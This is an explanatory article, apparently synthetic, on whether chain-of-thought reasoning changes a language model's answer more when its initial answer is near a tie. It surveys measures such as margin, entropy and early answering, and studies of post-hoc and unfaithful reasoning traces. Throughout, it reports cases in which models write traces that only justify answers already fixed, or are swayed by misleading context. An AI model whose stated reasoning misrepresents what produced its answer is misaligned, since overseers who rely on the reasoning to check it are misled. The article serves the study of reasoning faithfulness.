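# Does chain-of-thought decide the answer more often when a language model starts near a tie?

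## What a near tie is and what it means for reasoning to decide the answer

A large language model is a program that writes text one small piece at a time. Chain-of-thought, or the trace, is the reasoning text that such a model writes between a question and its final answer. Models tend to do better on mathematics and logic problems when they write this reasoning. But a model often leans towards one answer before it has written any reasoning, so the trace may not be an accurate account of how the model reached its answer, though people often read it as one.

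Suppose a language model is asked whether the Danube is longer than the Ural, and whether the Danube is longer than the Thames. When it has to answer immediately, it gives yes a probability of 55% for the Ural and 95% for the Thames (invented figures). If it reasons first, one half-remembered river length could change its answer about the Ural to no, or make it a firm yes. Its answer about the Thames would change only if the reasoning included something surprising, and the reasoning may only justify a yes that the model would have given anyway. The question is whether written reasoning really does affect the answer more when the model starts near a tie, as this example suggests.

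### How a model produces probabilities and a trace

A model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each step it computes a probability for every token that could come next. If the text so far is a question followed by "The answer is", the probabilities of "yes" and "no" at that position give the model's split between them. *How Chain-of-Thought Works?* (2025) applies this method to algebra problems with five options. The five most probable tokens at the answer position were the letters a to e, so rescaling their probabilities to add up to one was enough. For options longer than one token, Wan, Jia and Li (2025), in *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, average the log-probability over each option's tokens, exponentiate the averages and divide each result by the sum of the results.

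To write a trace, the model draws a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, give an example: 30% of a population own a television, 24% of those owners have at least four, and the question is what share of everyone has at least four. After the words "Let's think step by step" the model multiplies 0.24 by 0.3 and gets 7.2%. A follow-up prompt then asks for the single most likely answer, and the researchers read the probabilities of the option letters. With Q for the question, R for the trace and A for the answer, the whole process is

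P(R, A | Q) = P(R | Q) × P(A | Q, R)

The model writes a trace given the question, then answers given the question and the trace. An early lean could enter at either stage.

The first answer is the answer, or the set of probabilities over the options, that the model gives when it has to answer before any reasoning. Researchers obtain it in different ways. Lanham's group removed the whole reasoning trace and asked for the answer as usual. *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (2026) closes the model's thinking section while it is empty, adds the opening words of an answer, and labels the result A₀. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) uses a prompt that contains worked examples without their reasoning and an instruction to respond with the answer only.

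### Margin, log-odds and entropy

The margin is the gap between the two most probable options in the first answer. For the Ural question it is 0.10 (0.55 minus 0.45) and for the Thames question 0.90. A near tie is a question with a small margin. This definition sets no cut-off, so anyone who sorts questions this way has to pick one.

One can also measure the margin in log-probability. With two options, this is the absolute value of the log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), which is zero at an exact tie, 0.20 at 55% and 2.94 at 95%. This scale stretches the region near certainty, so going from 95% to 99% is as large a step as going from 55% to about 86%.

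Studies in this area often report entropy instead, a measure of how evenly the probability spreads over all the options. Wan and colleagues use the normalised form, which for n options is

H = −(p₁ ln p₁ + … + pₙ ln pₙ) / ln n

It is 0 when one option has all the probability and 1 when all options have equal shares. On yes/no questions, entropy and margin always put questions in the same order. With more options they can disagree badly:

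| First answer over four options | Margin | Normalised entropy | Effective number of options |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.48, 0.47, 0.03, 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.64 | 2.4 |
| 0.40, 0.20, 0.20, 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.96 | 3.8 |

The last column is the exponential of the unnormalised entropy, which Gonzàlez I Català, Bibiane-Schönlieb and colleagues (2026), in *Answer-Distribution Trajectories*, use as a count of the answers still in contention. Two options at 0.48 and 0.47 are nearly tied, but the entropy is only moderate because the other two options have little probability. The distribution with a leader at 0.40 has nearly maximal entropy but no tie at the top. Sorting by entropy would therefore wrongly rank the second distribution as closer to a tie. Gonzàlez I Català's group also point out that entropy doesn't show which answers hold the probability. Wan's group point out that it cannot distinguish a question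 on which every option looks plausible from one on which none does, and they add a measure of the total probability before rescaling.

Difficulty is also distinct from closeness to a tie. Wan and colleagues define a question's "empirical difficulty" as the log-probability of the best wrong option minus that of the correct one. A tie between the two gives zero, and a large positive value means that the model is confidently wrong. The most difficult yes/no questions are therefore those where the model's first answer is far from a tie. This matters because much of the evidence compares easy tasks with hard ones. For instance, *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) compares a benchmark made up mostly of recall questions with one of graduate-level science questions. That comparison bears on near ties only if the hard task contains more of them.

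### Measuring the starting point

Option probabilities are the most direct measure of how close a model is to a tie, and reading them takes little compute. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) studied a model fine-tuned to forecast real-world events. They inserted an empty thinking section, opened the answer field and read the probabilities in a single pass. These matched the results of sampling forced answers almost exactly (a correlation of 0.982). They also treated the spread of the candidates and the gap between the top two as separate signals, which the table above supports.

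But the probabilities of the answer options depend on where in the text they are measured. *Reasoning Instructions Can Break Answer Decoding in Vision–Language Models* (2026) reports an example from a model that takes images as well as text. Scoring the option letters immediately after a request to reason cut accuracy from 80.76% to 45.48%, and the model picked the first option about 94% of the time. When the model wrote out its reasoning before answering, accuracy was 75.24%. The letter probabilities immediately after the request were a poor guide to the answer because the text at that point called for reasoning to come next.

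*Thinking Inertia* (Lei, Lin and colleagues, 2026) found that reasoning models, which are trained to write a long trace before they answer, often go on reasoning visibly even when told not to. When the researchers began the models' responses with "The answer is", average accuracy over four models fell from 83.85% in the models' own no-thinking mode to 74.66% on yes/no questions, and from 77.68% to 59.93% on multiple choice. Lost reasoning cannot fully explain the drop on yes/no questions, because a plain instruction to answer directly also removed nearly all visible reasoning but left accuracy about nine points higher than the forced opening did. Some of the forced responses left the answer box empty or unclosed, which may account for part of the lost accuracy.

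The wording of the forced-answer prompt can also change the answer. *Stable Answers, Unfinished Reasoning* (2026) reports a test in which two phrasings of the prompt followed exactly the same partial trace. The two phrasings produced different answers 54% of the time in the first tenth of the trace and 16% of the time in the final third. Neither phrasing was noticeably more accurate. Near ties would produce some of this disagreement, because a small change of wording can change which answer is ahead. Still, a margin measured with a single prompt is unreliable, and one that holds across several wordings deserves more trust.

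Repeated sampling means forcing the answer many times and counting the results. It works without access to the model's probabilities, but it is noisy near a tie, where precision matters. With 100 samples, the standard error on a 55% share is about five points, which is too large to reliably distinguish a 55–45 split from an even one. The result also depends on temperature, a setting that sharpens or flattens the probabilities before each draw. At temperature zero, a model with a 55% probability of yes answers yes every time. At 0.5, the 55% becomes 60% for a one-token answer.

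One can ask the model how confident it is, but in the forecasting study, stated confidence was nearly the same with and without reasoning (a rank correlation of 0.90 on the main test set). Sarfati and colleagues concluded that it tracked the question's difficulty rather than whether reasoning would change the answer. Training can change this. *CALIBER* (2026) describes models trained to state their confidence before and after reasoning, and their confidence rose more on questions they got right than on those they got wrong. When there are more than two options, even a well-calibrated confidence in the favourite doesn't show its margin over the runner-up. If the favourite is at 48%, the runner-up could be at 47% or 20%.

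The remaining method is a probe, a small classifier that researchers train to read information from the model's internal activations. Its results depend on its design. Boppana and colleagues got near-chance results from simple linear probes at points throughout long traces, while probes that pooled activations across the text worked well. They also trained these probes to predict the final answer, so an output of 55% at the start means that the probe cannot confidently predict that answer, which is not quite the same as the model being near a tie at that point.

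### Ties before the reasoning and splits after it

That difference deserves a name on each side. A first-answer tie is a small margin before any reasoning. Split traces are another matter: generate many complete traces for the same question (resampling), and some end in yes and others in no. The share of traces that end in answer a is

P(final answer = a | Q) = Σ P(R | Q) × P(a | Q, R)

where the sum runs over every trace that the model could write. *Self-Improvement of Language Models by Post-Training on Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) uses a sum of this kind and observes that nobody can compute it directly, so researchers estimate it from samples, and the estimate again depends on temperature. Nothing forces the sum to equal the first answer.

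A model asked whether 7,919 × 13 is greater than 103,000 might be close to even if it has to answer at once. If it can work through the multiplication first, it should get 102,947 in nearly every trace and answer no, so there is a first-answer tie but hardly any split between the traces' final answers. The reverse can happen with a trick question, where the model gives the obvious answer with high probability when forced to answer at once, but only half of the traces notice the catch.

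*Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments* (2026) has data that point in this second direction, though they come from the middle of traces, not the start. The forced answer was correct at all 12 selected points, but only 48 of 96 complete continuations from those points (eight from each) ended correctly, compared with 94 of 96 from 12 matched control points. So a correct forced answer does not guarantee that the full reasoning will end correctly. However, the forced answer was produced by always taking the most probable token, so it may have been only slightly more probable than another answer. The experiment therefore does not establish that continuations reach different answers when the model is confident in the forced one.

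Certainty at the end of one trace also doesn't show that other traces would agree. If half the traces end in yes at 99% and half in no at 99%, the model is nearly certain in each trace but evenly split across traces. *The Cost of Reasoning* (2026), which also studied models that take images, found that after one round of reasoning and answering, the probability of the answer in later rounds rose to almost one without any gain in accuracy.

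### What "deciding the answer" could mean

Causal influence is how much the final answer changes when someone changes the trace and keeps the question the same. An experimenter can delete the trace, cut it short, put a mistake in it or swap in another one. Comparing the first answer with the final answer gives weaker evidence of causal influence, because the two answers come from different prompts and chance plays a part in both.

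Reasoning is post hoc when the answer was in effect fixed before the model wrote the trace, so the trace does not change the answer. Lanham and colleagues note that a trace does not cause the answer just because it comes first. In the forecasting study, the forced answer matched the most common reasoned answer on 67% of test questions. We would expect such agreement if much of the reasoning were post hoc, but it isn't proof. *Analysing Chain of Thought Dynamics* (2025) cautions that a trace may cover alternatives and return to the original answer, and therefore also tracks the answer's probability from step to step.

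A trace is faithful if it accurately reports what led the model to its answer. Faithfulness differs from causal influence, since a trace can change the answer and still omit what shaped the trace. Lanham et al. state that post hoc reasoning can be faithful and that reasoning that is not post hoc can be unfaithful.

The weaker of two claims about near ties is that answers that start near a tie change more often than settled ones. We should expect this even if the reasoning traces are blank, because sampling alone produces the same pattern. If a model choosing between two answers gives one of them a 55% probability, two samples drawn without reasoning will differ about half the time (2 × 0.55 × 0.45). At 95%, they will differ less than a tenth of the time.

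In the strong form of the claim, the content of the reasoning decides near ties. When the question is held fixed, the model tends to give whichever answer the trace supports, and this dependence is greater near a tie than away from one. To test this, an experiment has to change the content of the trace and record the margin of the first answer. Even a positive result would not show why the dependence is greater near a tie. A smaller shift may be enough to change the answer there, or a model that already strongly favors one answer may give its trace less weight or write one that supports that answer.

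## Why the same reasoning moves a near tie more than a settled answer

Suppose that on a yes/no question the final log-odds are simply the log-odds of the first answer plus a push from the trace:

final log-odds = first log-odds + push

In this illustration, which is not a finding about real models, a positive push favours yes and a negative one favours no. On the question about the Danube and the Ural, the model starts with a 55% probability of yes, which is 0.20 in log-odds. A trace with a push of −1.5 takes it to −1.30, or about 21%, and the answer flips to no. On the Thames question, the model starts at 95%, or 2.94. The same push takes it to 1.44, or about 81%, and the answer is still yes. The example shows how much we should expect from arithmetic alone.

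The model gave both traces the same weight by construction, but the probability of yes fell by 34 percentage points for the Ural and by 14 for the Thames. Someone who measured the change in probability might wrongly conclude that the model gave less weight to the trace about the Thames.

Bayes' theorem combines independent evidence by adding log-odds. A push of 1.5 corresponds to evidence that is about 4.5 times as likely if one answer is true as if the other is. But a trace often isn't independent evidence, because the same model writes it from the same knowledge. If a half-remembered river length already contributed to the 55%, adding it again counts it twice. There is more reason to count a trace in full when it works out something new, such as the result of a long multiplication.

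Real models sometimes behave roughly additively. In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025) asked Llama-3.1-8B whether it would say various statements. Before each question, they placed up to 128 example exchanges with answers that fitted a persona, such as a psychopath or a moral nihilist. They also steered the model by adding a fixed direction to its internal activations. In their formula, the log-odds are the sum of a starting value, a term for the examples and a term for the steering. The formula's predictions correlated at 0.98 with the model's probabilities on held-out data. However, examples are not reasoning traces, and the researchers fitted the formula to averages over many prompts, so this doesn't show that any single trace adds a fixed amount.

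A settled answer can still flip if the push is large enough. In the Thames example, the push towards no would have to exceed 2.94. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) describes an extreme case in which three models included a certain element in over 99% of their ordinary responses. When the researchers inserted hints into the trace, that share fell by 73 to 92 percentage points.

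### Flips without any information

Suppose the push for each trace is drawn from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation 1.5, and the final answer is the more probable option. The Ural answer then flips when the push is below −0.20, about 45% of the time, while the Thames answer flips only when the push is below −2.94, about 2.5% of the time.

A higher flip rate near a tie doesn't show that good reasoning settled the answer. Rewording the question or reordering the options would produce the same pattern if it moved the log-odds by similar amounts, even though neither change is evidence about which answer is correct.

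The direction of the flips is more informative than their number. If the first answer is right 55% of the time on questions like the one about the Ural, and random pushes flip 45% of the answers, whether right or wrong, accuracy drops to about 50.5%. Useful reasoning should change more answers from wrong to right than from right to wrong.

Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) observed flips of this uninformative kind in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*. They gave Gemma 3 12B a choice of two latitudes for a city, measured its confidence from the probabilities of the two options, and then asked for a final answer. In their baseline condition, the second prompt hid the first answer and had only a placeholder where advice would have been. The model still changed some answers, and the rate of change fell almost linearly as its initial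 confidence rose. This experiment directly compares near ties with settled answers, without any reasoning trace. The researchers attribute the changes to random sampling and the small differences between the prompts.

A model can change its answer even when that answer has a high token probability. In *Confidence in the Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2024), two GPT-4 models readily changed answers with a token probability of around 0.9 when given the simplest request to rethink them. Two other wordings produced fewer changes.

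### Three explanations

If reasoning changes near ties more often than settled answers, there are at least three possible reasons, and more than one could be true.

According to the gap explanation, near ties flip more often only because a smaller shift is enough to put a different answer ahead. It assumes that the model writes and uses its traces in the same way whatever the margin, as in the river example so far.

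According to the discounting explanation, a model that is already sure gives less weight to the trace. If it gave the trace about the Thames half as much weight, the push would shrink from −1.5 to −0.75, and the probability of yes would fall from 95% to 90% instead of to 81%.

According to the biased-writing explanation, a model that is already sure writes a trace that supports its first answer. The pushes on the Thames question might then average +1.5 instead of zero. A trace supporting "no" would still have its full effect on the answer, but the model would rarely write one.

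Biased writing changes which traces the model writes, P(R | Q), while discounting changes how it answers from them, P(A | Q, R).

All three explanations predict more flips near a tie. With the random pushes above, the gap alone gives a flip rate of 2.5% on the Thames question. Halving the weight of every push lowers the rate to about 0.004%, and shifting the average push to +1.5 lowers it to about 0.15%. If discounting and biased writing happen only when the model is sure, the rate on the Ural question is 45% in every case. A researcher who found 45% near ties and almost no flips elsewhere could not tell which explanation was right without knowing how strong the pushes were.

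| Explanation | Flip rate | Log-odds shift from the model's own traces | Log-odds shift from the same trace by another writer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap | Higher near a tie | Similar at every margin, in both directions | Same at every margin |
| Discounting | Higher near a tie | Smaller when the model starts out sure | Smaller when the model starts out sure |
| Biased writing | Higher near a tie | Mostly towards the first answer when the model starts out sure | Same at every margin |

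Only discounting predicts that the same trace will move the log-odds further when the model starts near a tie. Biased writing predicts that another writer's traces will flip settled answers more often than the model's own traces, because the other writer isn't biased toward the model's first answer.

*ClashEval* (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2024) asked models factual questions, then asked again with a document in which the researchers had often altered the answer. For every ten-point rise in the probability a model gave its first answer, it adopted the document's answer 1 to 4.5 percentage points less often, depending on the subject and the model. Biased writing can't explain this decline, since the models did not write the documents. But the decline would appear whether the document pushed equally hard on every question or less hard when the model was surer, so flip rates can't separate those two explanations.

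Kumaran's group controlled the strength of the opposing advice more closely in another condition, where they told the model that a second, fictitious model had chosen the opposite latitude and gave that model's accuracy. With its first answer hidden, the model switched less than half the time once its initial confidence exceeded a threshold. The threshold rose with the stated accuracy of the advice, from 77% at 50% accuracy to 92% at 60% and 96% at 70%.

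If the advice adds to the model's log-odds, the model should switch half the time when the advice cancels its preference for its first answer, so each threshold gives how far the advice shifts the log-odds.

| Stated accuracy of the advice | Confidence at which half of the answers switched | Implied push | Push according to Bayes' theorem |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 77% | 1.2 | 0 |
| 60% | 92% | 2.4 | 0.4 |
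| 70% | 96% | 3.2 | 0.8 |

So advice no better than a coin toss had about the same effect as evidence favouring the other answer by more than three to one. Across all levels of accuracy, opposing advice moved the model's confidence 2.58 times as far as Bayes' theorem would justify, compared with 1.10 times for advice that agreed with the first answer. This overreaction is hard to reconcile with a general tendency to dismiss contrary evidence. The model may still have given opposing advice less weight when it was confident than when it was unsure. The steep drop in the switching rate around each threshold isn't evidence of this, because a fixed push also stops flipping answers once the log-odds of the first answer exceed it. The advice also contained only a verdict and its stated accuracy, so a trace that gives reasons could have a different effect.

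### How much of the variation comes from the trace

One can also leave the first answer aside and ask how much the final answer depends on which trace the model happens to write. Let A be 1 if the final answer is yes and 0 if it is no, and let p(R) be the chance of yes given trace R. Over many traces for the same question,

Var(A) = E[p(R)(1 − p(R))] + Var(p(R))

*MMR1* (2025), a paper on training models that take images as well as text, applies the same decomposition to whether the final answer is correct. The average of p(R)(1 − p(R)) is the randomness that remains after the model finishes its trace, and Var(p(R)) is the variation between traces.

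Suppose that half of the traces leave the model with a 98% chance of answering yes and half leave it with a 2% chance. The final answers split evenly, so their total variance is 0.25. After any one trace, only 0.98 × 0.02 = 0.0196 remains. The other 0.2304, about 92% of the total, comes from the choice of trace. Now suppose that every trace leaves the model with a 50% chance of answering yes. The total variance is still 0.25, but all of it comes from the final random draw and none from the choice of trace. For the random pushes on the Ural question, the choice of trace accounts for about 29% of the variance if the model samples its answer.

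Distinguishing these cases requires an estimate of p(R) for each trace, either from the option probabilities or from sampling several answers after the same trace. Counting the final answers is not enough. When the answer is sampled at temperature zero, p(R) is always 0 or 1, so the choice of trace accounts for all of the variance, even if the model gives an option a probability of 51% after some traces and 49% after others.

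The share can also be high on a settled question. If 95% of traces leave the model at 99.9% yes and the rest leave it at 0.1%, the choice of trace accounts for about 98% of the variance, but the total variance is only 0.048. Comparing near ties with settled answers therefore requires the amount of variance between traces as well as the share. This matters because a trace often leaves little doubt about the answer. *The Cost of Reasoning* reports that reasoning which builds towards a conclusion raises the probability of the matching answer, even if the trace never states that answer verbatim.

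Sampling many traces for one question identifies a causal effect. The question's wording, its difficulty and the first answer stay the same, and only chance determines which trace the model writes, much as random assignment determines who gets a treatment in a medical trial. If some traces leave the model with a 98% probability of giving an answer and others leave it with 2% for the same answer, the text of the traces must be responsible.

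But this is the effect of the whole trace. Two traces that diverge at an early step usually differ in everything that follows, so comparing them can't show whether the early step, a later calculation or the closing sentence changed the answer. The closing sentence may have most of the direct effect. In *When Reasoning Traces Conflict with Evidence* (2026), two Qwen3 models answered questions using an earlier trace and a set of evidence paragraphs. With only the final line of the trace, their accuracy stayed within 2.0 percentage points of their accuracy with the full trace, while removing only that line lowered accuracy by 2.9 to 8.5 points. Earlier steps could still have mattered by leading to the final line. Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues also found that traces with the same final answer could differ widely in how often the leading answer changed along the way, so the final answer alone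 doesn't show how a trace reached it. Resampling from chosen points inside a trace gets closer to finding the step that mattered.

### An experiment that would separate the explanations

Only the traces are randomly assigned, so questions that start near a tie may also differ from settled ones in difficulty, subject and how much reasoning can contribute. An experiment could separate the explanations by inserting equally strong traces for yes and for no across a range of starting margins, with difficulty held fixed.

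The most useful measure is the difference between the final log-odds after a trace arguing for yes and after one arguing for no. Subtracting cancels the log-odds of the first answer, along with any error in measuring them. If the traces shifted the log-odds by 1.5 in each direction, the Ural question would end at 85% or 21%, and the Thames question at 98.8% or 81%. Both pairs are 3.0 apart in log-odds, as the gap explanation predicts. If the model discounted the Thames traces by half, that question would end at 97.6% or 90%, only 1.5 apart. Biased writing predicts 3.0 for both questions when the traces come from outside the model, so testing for it also requires checking whether the model's own traces favour its first answer more strongly when it starts out sure.

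Wan and colleagues used a similar design. They gave one model's traces to another and sorted the results by the second model's confidence, but they measured whether the second model followed the trace rather than how far its log-odds moved.

Some of the details could easily spoil the result:

- **Stated answers.** The inserted traces should argue for an answer without stating it. *When Reasoning Traces Conflict with Evidence* found that models often copied a wrong answer from the trace. If they did so at every margin, the copying would hide any difference in how they weighed the argument.
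- **Meaningless text.** Adding any text at all may move the log-odds, so some runs should contain irrelevant text of the same length. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Future*, used a short description of a town library for this purpose.
- **Unaltered traces.** *Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering* (2026) followed the probability of a wrong answer that the researchers had suggested in the prompt. It typically reached 50% only about 72% of the way through the trace. Without matched traces from prompts that lacked the suggestion, the researchers could not tell how much of this late rise was the model's ordinary tendency to commit late.
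- **A hidden first answer.** In Kumaran's experiment, the model changed its answer 32.5% of the time when the second prompt hid the first answer and 13.1% when it showed it. The first answer should therefore come from a separate run and stay out of the text that the model sees later.
- **Direct probabilities.** Moving from 99% to 99.9% is a shift of 2.3 in log-odds, but a hundred sampled answers could easily miss it.

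Making the traces equally strong is harder. If a researcher calls two traces equal because they move the model's log-odds equally, discounting disappears by definition. Strength has to be measured another way, such as by a stated accuracy or the judgement of people who don't know the model's first answer. Differences in how plausible the answers are also make traces hard to match. In one example from Wu and colleagues, GPT-4o at first gave the maximum daily dose of a drug as 20 mg. It adopted 45 mg from an altered document but not 300 mg. A trace concluding that the Thames is longer than the Danube is similarly hard to make convincing. It might fail because the argument is weak, and that failure would look like discounting.

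A way around this is to keep the question and the trace the same and change the margin by steering. In Bigelow and colleagues' formula, steering adds a constant to the log-odds, so it could move a question from a near tie to a settled answer without changing its difficulty. But the effect of steering has to last while the model reads the trace. Li's group steered models' predictions about a biased coin and then showed them sixteen more tosses. When they steered only once, before the tosses, the tosses removed most or nearly all of the effect in two 8-billion-parameter models, while an irrelevant passage left it in place. In a larger model, the effect lasted about as well as a prediction based on real tosses. Steering continuously avoids this problem, but then the steering itself counteracts the evidence, and it may not do so in the same way as an ordinary confident answer.

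The margin may not be what determines how far an answer moves. Li and colleagues also gave models either a full record of 64 tosses or a summary of the counts, and chose cases in which the two led to nearly the same estimate. They then added the same sixteen tosses to both. In four of six models, the estimate based on the summary moved 1.6 to 2.2 times as far as the one based on the record. In a fifth, the estimate based on the record moved 2.5 times as far as the one based on the summary. So answers with the same probability can differ in how easily new evidence moves them. If a model's confident answers also tend to be harder to move for some other reason, sorting by margin would produce the pattern that discounting predicts even if the margin didn't cause it. To check this, the experiment would need near ties that are hard to move and confident answers that are easy to move.

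## Cutting the reasoning short and asking for an answer

Researchers can test whether a trace changes the answer by cutting it short and making the model answer from what is left. Suppose a model writes four sentences about the Danube and the Ural and then answers no. A researcher deletes the last sentence and asks again, then deletes the last two, and so on until no reasoning remains. If the model answers yes with only the first sentence left but no with the first two, the second sentence seems to have changed the answer. If it answers no at every cut, it apparently would have answered no without the reasoning.

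### The original experiment

Lanham and colleagues introduced this test in 2023 and called it early answering. They used a 175-billion-parameter model, fine-tuned as a helpful assistant, and eight multiple-choice tasks that they expected to benefit from reasoning. The model did best on ARC Easy, a set of grade-school science questions. It did worst on AQuA, a set of algebra word problems, and LogiQA, a set of logic questions from China's civil service exam.

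For each question, the model wrote 100 traces, which averaged four sentences. The researchers cut each trace before the first sentence and after every sentence, and added the remaining text to the original prompt. They then checked whether the model gave the same answer as it had with the complete trace.

The researchers plotted the share of answers that matched the final one against how much of the trace remained. Their score is the area between this curve and the line at 100%, averaged over traces of different lengths, with each length weighted by how common it was. The score is zero if cutting the trace never changes the answer. A score of 0.44 means that, averaged over the whole range of cuts, about 44% of answers differed from the final one.

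| Task | Score | Accuracy without reasoning | Gain from reasoning (points) | Most answers that could change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA | 0.44 | 28% | 15.3 | 100% |
| LogiQA | 0.26 | 42% | 1.0 | 100% |
| MMLU | 0.12 | 68% | 3.8 | 61% |
| HellaSwag | 0.12 | 71% | −4.7 | 63% |
| TruthfulQA | 0.11 | 59% | 4.4 | 78% |
| OpenBookQA | 0.07 | 82% | 2.7 | 34% |
| ARC Challenge | 0.05 | 88% | 2.3 | 22% |
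| ARC Easy | 0.02 | 96% | 0.8 | 8% |

The last column is an upper limit that follows from the accuracy figures, as explained below. On AQuA, the trace changed the answer more than 60% of the time, and traces cut before the last two sentences seldom led to the final answer. On OpenBookQA and the two ARC tasks, the trace changed the answer less than 10% of the time. When the researchers inserted mistakes into the traces instead of cutting them, the tasks ranked in almost the same order.

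The score combines how often the answer changes with how late it changes. Suppose traces are four sentences long and the curve is a straight line between cuts. If 60% of answers change, always in the first sentence, the score is 0.075. If only 10% change, always in the last sentence, the score is 0.0875. One sentence may be enough to settle a near tie, so a set of near ties could score lower than a set of mostly settled questions with a few late reversals.

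### The score mostly follows accuracy

Across the eight tasks, the score correlates much more strongly with accuracy without reasoning (rank correlation −0.92) than with the gain from reasoning (0.35). LogiQA has the second-highest score, though reasoning raised accuracy on it by only one point, and HellaSwag ties for third, though reasoning lowered accuracy on it. Reasoning can change many answers without improving accuracy if it makes correct answers wrong about as often as it fixes wrong ones.

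Lanham's group suggest that the model may rely more on its reasoning when it is less able to do the task without it. Part of the pattern follows from the error rates alone. If the answers with and without reasoning differ, at least one is wrong, so the share of answers that change can't exceed the sum of the two error rates. On ARC Easy, the model was wrong 4% of the time both with and without reasoning, so at most about 8% of its answers could have changed. On AQuA, the error rates were 72% without reasoning and 57% with it, which add up to more than 100%, so they set no limit.

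A rough correction is to divide each score by this ceiling. AQuA stays at 0.44 and LogiQA at 0.26, while the other six tasks end up between 0.14 and 0.25, with ARC Easy at the top of that range. Apart from AQuA, most of the differences between tasks disappear. The correction is only approximate because the ceiling applies strictly only when the whole trace is missing, and because rounding badly distorts a score as small as 0.02. But it suggests that the very low scores on easy tasks are weak evidence of how the model uses its reasoning there.

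Low accuracy also doesn't mean that the model started near a tie, because it may have been confidently wrong. If its first answers on AQuA were usually confident and wrong, the reasoning was overturning strong first answers, which should seldom happen if the claim about near ties is right. Lanham's group read the probabilities of all the options, which is enough to compute a margin, but their scores compare tasks of different difficulty.

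The same problem affects their results on model size. For these they used a measure that takes less compute because it compares only the answer with no trace and the answer with the full trace. On seven of the eight tasks, a model with 13 billion parameters changed its answer more often than the one with 175 billion. To control the difficulty, they also gave the models sums of 2, 4, 8 or 16 numbers with two or three digits each. Larger models kept their no-trace answer more often, and models of any given size kept it more often on easier sums.

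Lanham's group had predicted this because a larger model may already predict the answer confidently without the trace. That is close to the claim about near ties. But the experiment varied size and difficulty, not how close the model started to a tie, and a larger model that keeps more of its answers may be right more often at the start.

### Agreement that comes from favouring a letter

A model can also give the same answer twice because it is biased toward a particular answer letter. Bentham, Stringham and Marasović (2024), in *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy*, repeated the model-size experiment with three families of open models, Llama 2, FLAN-T5 (and the larger FLAN-UL2) and Pythia DPO, ranging from 70 million to 70 billion parameters. Many of the small models did no better than guessing, yet some of them gave the same answer with and without reasoning surprisingly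 often.

To correct for this, the researchers shuffled the options and asked each question again, both times without reasoning. They then divided one rate by the other:

normalised measure = (share of questions with the same answer with and without reasoning) / (share with the same letter before and after shuffling)

On questions with four options, a model that always picks A would have both shares equal to 1, so the measure would be 1. A model that guesses at random would have both shares equal to 0.25, so the measure would again be 1. If a model is always right, with or without reasoning, its two answers always agree. After shuffling, though, it picks the same letter only when the correct option stays in place, about a quarter of the time, so the measure is 4. A value near 1 therefore means that the agreement is no greater than favoring a letter or guessing would produce.

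On the original measure, agreement in the Pythia models fell and then rose again as size increased, a V-shaped pattern like the one Lanham's group had found. After the correction, the V became much shallower, because much of the agreement in the smallest models had come from favouring certain letters. In the Llama 2 models, agreement rose with size on both measures, so the finding that larger models keep more of their first answers held up in at least one other family.

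Bentham and colleagues then compared both measures with accuracy across models and tasks. Accuracy explained 2.5% of the variation in the original measure and 74% in the normalised one. They concluded that how often reasoning changes answers is a poor measure of faithfulness, since it may largely reflect the model's accuracy.

The 74% needs careful interpretation because the correction helps to produce it. As the imaginary models show, only a model that follows the content of the options can score well above 1, and accurate models follow the content by definition. The figure is still consistent with the ceiling in the Lanham group's results, since a model that is nearly always right has few answers left to change. High agreement came from knowledge in the capable models and from a preference for certain answer letters in the weak ones. Agreement therefore had little to do with accuracy across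 all the models, which makes the 2.5% less surprising.

A bias towards certain option letters also affects the measurement of near ties. A model that can't tell two answers apart but tends to choose A might give A 70% and B 30%. The margin of 0.40 makes the question look fairly settled, but shuffling the options would show that the model favours neither answer. Bentham's group didn't sort questions by margin either; they compared models and tasks. A study that does sort by margin could usefully add their check on option order.

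More recent work finds a different link between accuracy and faithfulness. *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi, 2026) tested automatic measures against human judgements of whether traces were faithful. Marking every trace with a wrong answer as unfaithful matched or beat every purpose-built metric, scoring 0.696, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. This is because 69% of the traces that people judged unfaithful ended in a wrong answer.

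On these judgements, unfaithful reasoning is most common where the model is wrong. If unchanged answers are taken as a sign of unfaithfulness, it instead appears most common where the model is right, at least in the comparisons between tasks and models above. The two approaches can't be measuring the same thing, which is a reason to treat early answering as a test of causal influence only.

### Following the probability of the final answer

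Besides counting changed answers, *Analysing Chain of Thought Dynamics* (Lewis-Lim and colleagues, published at the EMNLP conference in 2025) followed the probability of the final answer through the trace. After each step of the trace, the researchers added a request to answer from the reasoning so far and read the probability of the option that the model eventually chose. They call the result a confidence trajectory:

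cᵢ = P(final answer | question, steps 1 to i)

The study covered eight models of three kinds. Instruction-tuned models are ordinary chat assistants. Reasoning-trained models (Qwen3-32B and QwQ-32B) were trained further with reinforcement learning to write long reasoning traces. Distilled models learned to reason by imitating the traces of a stronger model, here DeepSeek-R1. The questions covered common sense, story-based puzzles, law school admission tests (LSAT) and graduate-level science (GPQA). Most came from tasks on which earlier work had found little benefit from reasoning.

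Reasoning changed the first answer in 65% of cases for the distilled models, 25% for the instruction-tuned ones and 24% for the reasoning-trained ones. The instruction-tuned models had mostly flat trajectories, except on harder tasks such as GPQA. The distilled models' trajectories rose, often with a sharp jump near the end and frequently at the very last step. Qwen3-32B's trajectories were mostly flat except on GPQA, while QwQ-32B's moved more, even when the answer stayed the same. *Analysing Chain of Thought Dynamics* concludes in its published abstract that distilled models rely heavily on their reasoning and the other two kinds often use it post hoc.

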